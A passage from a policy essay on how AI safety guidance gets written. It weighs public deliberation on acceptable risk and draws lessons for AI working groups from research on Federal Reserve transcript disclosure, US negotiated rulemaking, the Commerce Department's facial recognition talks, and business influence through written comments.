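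Supporters of consulting the public usually reply that how much risk to accept is a question of values. An engineer can estimate how likely a model is to help an attacker, but that estimate does not settle whether cheaper software or faster medical research is worth the danger. The people who would bear the harm have as good a claim as the engineer to decide that. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* adds that decisions made without the public will lack legitimacy and may provoke a backlash.

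This reply is convincing about who should decide, but people cannot judge whether a risk is acceptable without some idea of its size, and the Delphi experts disagreed widely about the chance of a catastrophe. Deliberation helps, unlike a quick online vote, because participants can hear the competing estimates and ask what they are based on.

The exercises so far have also mostly avoided asking how much danger people would accept in return for AI's benefits, the question on which the public has the strongest claim to a say. The news study asked for solutions, where expertise matters most, and Anthropic asked how a chatbot should behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged each answer without weighing one principle against another. None of the three asked what level of risk is acceptable, even though the companies' own safety frameworks are especially weak on defining it.

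A citizens' panel could consider a specific case. Suppose a new model might speed up the search for cancer drugs but has an estimated one-in-1,000 chance of helping someone carry out a deadly attack. After hearing from experts who dispute the estimate, the panel could decide whether to accept a six-month delay for more safety work, and what level of risk would change its decision. The answer would depend partly on how the organisers described the drugs and the attack, so they would need to publish the briefing material with the result.

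## What research in other fields found about closed meetings and negotiated rules

Much of the argument over AI working groups rests on claims that nobody has tested on such groups, such as that people speak more freely in private, or that companies accept rules more readily if they helped write them. Researchers have tested similar claims on US interest-rate meetings and federal regulations, which left transcripts, court records and published rules.

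### The Federal Reserve's forgotten transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates in the United States. Its 19 members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve and the presidents of its 12 regional banks, and 12 of them can vote at any one time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help with the minutes, and members believed that staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, after pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members could assume that it would treat new ones the same way.

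The chair, Alan Greenspan, had opposed publication. He told Congress that members needed to test half-formed ideas on each other, and that a public record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Organisers of closed AI meetings defend the Chatham House Rule in much the same way.

Researchers call an event like this a natural experiment because the same people did the same job before and after a change they had neither expected nor requested. If they spoke differently after October 1993, publicity is a likely cause.

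*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members voiced disagreement less often once they knew that outsiders would eventually read what they said. Votes could not show this, because under Greenspan they were nearly always unanimous or close to it. Ellen Meade had therefore read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and noted whether each member accepted Greenspan's proposed interest rate or wanted a lower or higher one, which gave 1,205 stated preferences.

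A later study, *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017), found a benefit as well. It used software to compare the four years before the discovery with the four years after. It separated the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare for weeks, from the discussion of policy, in which they react to the chair's proposal. To limit the effect of new appointments, it followed only members who were on the committee in late 1993.

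| Average per member | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Up 10% (weak evidence) | Up 30% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | Down 16% |
| Questions | No clear change | Down 29% |
| Numbers quoted | Up 53% | Up 45% |

Members talked for longer, quoted more figures and asked each other fewer questions about policy. The number of statements may have fallen less than the transcripts show, because the Fed began to edit them lightly after 1993 and may have removed brief interjections. The economy was also changing, which affects what a rate-setting committee talks about.

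Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members with each other. People new to the Fed have the most to gain or lose from their reputation, so publicity should affect them more than veterans. In the discussion of the economy, the increase in the use of numbers was larger for newcomers than for colleagues with 20 more years of experience, by about four numbers per meeting. The average before 1993 was about eight numbers per meeting. Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics, which suggests that they were preparing harder.

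Relative to the veterans, the newcomers made fewer statements, asked fewer questions and kept to a narrower range of topics in the policy discussion than before. They also became slightly more likely to go along with Greenspan, by about 3.5% of the earlier average, but this effect was not statistically significant when the researchers used Meade's record of dissent instead of their software's estimate.

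To compare the gain in preparation with the loss of candour, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's topics turned up in what others said later, a method similar to ranking web pages by the links they receive. The newcomers' influence rose after 1993, including their influence on Greenspan at the following meeting. The researchers concluded that the gain was at least as large as the loss. However, they did not test whether the committee set better interest rates, and members can take up a colleague's topic without making better decisions.

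Publishing transcripts might well make members of AI groups less candid without making them prepare much more. Members of the Fed's committee meet eight times a year, have staff to brief them and build a reputation in a single field. A guest at one afternoon workshop has less reason to spend weeks preparing. An engineer from an AI company also has to consider her employer's legal position and her own career, so a transcript with names could silence her more than it silenced central bankers. Delaying publication wouldn't help much. The Fed's committee members changed their behaviour even though publication was five years away, and a five-year-old discussion of AI safeguards would be nearly useless.

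These studies support keeping some discussions private, but they concern word-for-word transcripts and give no reason to withhold the members' employers, the first draft or a list of rejected items. The Institute for Security and Technology could have published all three for its 39 strategies without revealing what anyone said in the two meetings.

The Fed's history also suggests caution when a group reports a consensus. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas, 2025) describes widespread disagreement among members who presented a united front, which it attributes partly to the chair's unusual power. The person who drafts a list of AI mitigations often has similar power.

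Publicity can also push the real debate into private conversations. In the 1990s Greenspan visited the other governors individually in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning, according to Laurence Meyer, who was one of them. These visits probably don't explain the results of Hansen and colleagues, who found stronger effects when they left out the governors and studied only the regional presidents. But Fed members take seriously a US law against settling public business in private. Most AI working groups have no such rule, so if a convener published its transcripts, a company could make its case to the drafter by phone instead.

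### How negotiated rulemaking works

A US agency normally writes a proposed regulation itself and then invites public comment. In negotiated rulemaking, representatives of the affected parties draft the proposal together first. Congress formally authorised the procedure in 1990, and it works like this:

1. The agency decides whether the rule affects a limited number of identifiable interests and whether they are reasonably likely to agree.
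2. It publishes the subject, a list of those interests and the names of the people it proposes to represent them. Anyone who would be significantly affected and feels left out can apply to join.
3. A committee, normally of no more than 25 people and including someone from the agency, meets in public. Consensus means that everyone agrees, unless the members unanimously choose a looser definition.
4. The agency usually adopts the agreed text as its proposal, though it doesn't have to, and takes comments from the public.
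5. It issues the final rule, which opponents can challenge in court. Judges give the rule no extra weight because a committee agreed on it.

The procedure resembles a multi-stakeholder working group but has safeguards that most of the AI groups lack. The second step is especially useful. The Institute for Security and Technology never published a list of the interests it thought its strategies would affect, so nobody could point out any it had missed.

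Supporters of negotiated rulemaking expected faster rules and fewer lawsuits, because opposing sides would settle their differences at the start. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* describes support from both parties but notes doubts that the process speeds up rulemaking or reduces lawsuits.

### Did negotiation save time or prevent lawsuits?

*Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) identified every negotiated rulemaking that federal agencies had announced by the end of 1996. There were 67, of which 35 had led to a final rule, 19 were unfinished and 13 had been dropped. Those 35 rules made up less than 0.1% of all final rules since 1983. The quickest, on drawbridges in Chicago, took 179 days. The slowest, on protecting farm workers from pesticides, took nearly seven years, and one party left the negotiations.

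To compare negotiated rules with ordinary ones, Coglianese focused on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had used negotiation most. An earlier study by Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong had found that negotiation saved the agency 11 months, but the study included only four negotiated rules.

| EPA rules | Average days | Median days |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial rules of all kinds, Kerwin and Furlong | 1,108 | 872 |
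| Their four negotiated rules | 778 | 868 |
| All 12 finished negotiated rules, Coglianese | 1,013 | 777 |
| The same 12 plus three unfinished ones | 1,129 | 1,104 |

The last row counts the three unfinished rules as completed at the end of 1996, so the true average would be higher, though the median would stay the same. Coglianese also measured from the public announcement of a committee, a later starting point than Kerwin and Furlong used, which makes negotiation look about four months quicker. Even so, negotiation saved no time on average. It also takes more of people's working hours, because they have to attend the sessions and read the material as well as deal with the later comments.

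Opponents challenged six of the 12 negotiated rules in court, or 50%. In court records, the rate was 26% for all the EPA's rules from 1987 to 1991, and 35% for significant rules under two major environmental laws. Officials and scholars had often repeated that opponents challenged 80% of the EPA's rules, but Coglianese traced this figure to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis behind it.

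Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If the true rate of legal challenge for negotiated rules were 35%, chance alone would produce six or more challenges about one time in five. But a government review had put the rate at 20%, which would produce six or more only about one time in 50. The evidence against the supporters' claim is therefore much stronger than the evidence that negotiation causes lawsuits.

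Defenders of negotiated rules disputed how Coglianese had counted. Philip Harter, who had turned the idea into a workable procedure in 1982, objected to how he measured the time the rules took. One rule, on leaks from chemical equipment, took five years because Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act after the negotiations and the agency folded the rule into a larger one. Without that rule, the average for the finished rules falls from 1,013 days to about 940. Coglianese answered that new laws delay ordinary rules too.

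Harter also argued that lawsuits against rules are not all equivalent. For example, an oil company sued over the negotiated rule on cleaner petrol because of an inconsistency that the agency admitted was a mistake and corrected. An association of tank truck operators, which had no representative on the committee, sued because the rule made its members liable for the fuel they carried, and the agency settled. A simple count gives a lawsuit over a mistake the same weight as an attack on the whole rule, though Coglianese counted lawsuits against ordinary rules the same way.

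Schuck and Kochevar (2014), in *Reg Neg Redux*, raise the problem of selection. If agencies chose negotiation for rules that were already likely to be slow or contested, negotiation could have helped even if the results were only average. Schuck had proposed negotiated rulemaking in 1979, so he is not neutral, but the objection is serious. Coglianese had looked for signs that the negotiated rules were harder from the start and found none. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (Coglianese, 2001), he rejected Harter's criticisms, including the claim that negotiation at least produced better rules, for which he saw no credible evidence.

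Nobody can sue over a voluntary list of AI practices, so the figures on lawsuits do not apply directly. The nearest equivalent to a lawsuit is a refusal to adopt the list. Meta refused to sign the European code, which suggests that consulting a company does not guarantee its support either.

The tank truck case applies better to AI. Partnership on AI's first guidance overlooked the services that host AI models, much as the petrol committee overlooked the companies that transport the fuel. The truck operators could go to court and get the rule changed, but people overlooked by an AI working group can only write to the drafter and hope for a revision.

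### Bargaining in place of reasons

Critics also objected to negotiated rules in principle. In 1996 the federal judge Richard Posner wrote that one agency's promise to abide by a negotiated consensus sounded like "an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated". The law professor William Funk argued that participants in the negotiations on wood stoves had used scientific data as bargaining chips, and that the agency involved then presented the result as its own reasoned decision.

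Schuck and Kochevar reply that interest groups also bargain over ordinary rules, but less visibly. They add that a negotiated rule still has to go through public comment and can go before a judge, so a bad bargain should come to light. This is a good defence of negotiated rulemaking, but it doesn't apply to most AI lists. Strategy 36 on the Institute for Security and Technology's list, for example, lets each company decide how often outsiders review its model, and if that wording came from a bargain, no public comment or court case will reveal it.

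Schuck and Kochevar think negotiation works best when an agency can easily identify the parties and those parties are likely to make concessions. A group writing about one technical problem at a handful of companies, such as the SL5 Task Force on AI security, comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. A group writing a general list of practices for every organisation that builds or uses AI does not, because the list would affect almost everyone.

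### Satisfied participants

Negotiation that does not save time might still be worthwhile if the people involved learn more and trust the result. *An Evaluation of Negotiated Rulemaking at the Environmental Protection Agency* (Kerwin and Langbein, 1995) drew on interviews with about 100 participants in eight of the agency's negotiations. According to Coglianese, 78% of them said the benefits of taking part had exceeded the costs, though environmental groups were significantly less satisfied than others.

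For comparison, Kerwin and Langbein then interviewed about 50 people who had taken part in six ordinary rulemakings. Among the negotiators, 85% said the benefits at least equalled the costs, compared with 76% of participants in the ordinary rulemakings. The difference was not statistically significant. Most people who spend time trying to influence a rule apparently think it was worthwhile, whatever the procedure.

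In *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, Freeman and Langbein (2001) drew more favourable conclusions from the same interviews. They found that negotiation was better at producing information, helping participants learn and building trust, and that it made the rules more legitimate. But they defined legitimacy as a rule's acceptability to the people who helped develop it, so a rule could score highly even if everyone else strongly disliked it. The EPA supported this research into its own procedure.

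The cost of taking part also matters, because groups differ in what they can afford. Langbein and Kerwin found in 2000 that negotiators spent nearly twice as much as participants in ordinary rulemaking, relative to their resources. *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation* raises the concern that agencies that negotiate will respond more to the best-funded interests. In the interviews that Freeman and Langbein analysed, smaller and poorer groups reported having fewer resources than the others, but this did not appear to give richer groups undue influence over the outcome. That is reassuring, but the finding depends largely on the accounts of participants, who cannot always tell why they lost an argument.

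Of the evidence on negotiated rules, the findings on learning and trust probably apply best to AI groups, because learning and trust depend on people talking face to face rather than on legal force. These findings also explain why participants' praise for a text is weak evidence that the text is good. The interviews suggest, for example, that contributors to Partnership on AI's deployment guidance would have praised it after almost any reasonable process.

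### The talks on facial recognition

In negotiated rulemaking, companies know that the agency can write a rule without them if the talks fail. The US Commerce Department had no such power when it convened talks in February 2014 on a voluntary privacy code for the commercial use of facial recognition. The meetings were open to the public, and companies, trade associations and privacy groups took part.

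In June 2015, after 16 months, nine privacy and consumer groups left the talks together, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology. They had asked that companies get permission before using facial recognition to identify by name a person walking down a public street, the least controversial case they could think of. The companies and trade associations did not agree even to that, although Illinois and Texas already required consent before companies collected facial recognition data.

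The department continued with those who stayed, and in June 2016 they completed the *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use*. The document encourages companies to tell people about their use of the technology, protect the data and offer some control over sharing it with unrelated companies. It also encourages them to consider whether people are enrolled voluntarily, but does not require consent. It does not cover use by the police or other parts of government.

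The privacy groups' departure drew attention to the disagreement but did not get them the rule they wanted, and it left fewer people to argue for stronger wording. Staying might not have achieved more, because companies could carry on as before without an agreement and so had little reason to concede anything. Anyone could watch the companies refuse, but that did not give them more reason to concede.

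This case applies to AI lists more directly than the others, because the product was voluntary, the membership was loose and no court could review the result. Reporters Without Borders also left the European drafting without stopping it. A convener can at least record a walkout in the final text, naming those who left and the proposal that divided the group. Otherwise, later readers may assume that everyone who started the process agreed to the document.

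### Whose comments change a rule?

Submitting written comments takes fewer resources than attending 16 months of meetings, but the right to comment does not give everyone equal influence. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), the political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 US federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They compared each proposed rule with the final version and with what commenters had asked for. Agencies appeared to change their rules to suit business commenters but not other commenters.

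The pattern does not prove that agencies favour businesses. Companies may have had better information about what was practical, and agencies may have accounted for other groups' views before publishing a proposal. Yackee and Yackee also studied fairly routine rules, with roughly 50 comments each. An agency might behave differently when thousands of people write in, although thousands wrote to the White House about copyright in 2025 and the AI Action Plan did not mention it.

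Companies could have even more influence over voluntary AI guidance. An agency that issues a binding rule has to respond to significant comments, and a court can overturn the rule if the agency ignores them. NIST has no comparable duty when it revises voluntary guidance. It also has a reason to listen to companies that a regulator does not have, because it needs them to adopt the guidance.

Researchers could test this by applying Yackee and Yackee's method to NIST's generative AI profile, since the draft, the comments and the final version are all public.
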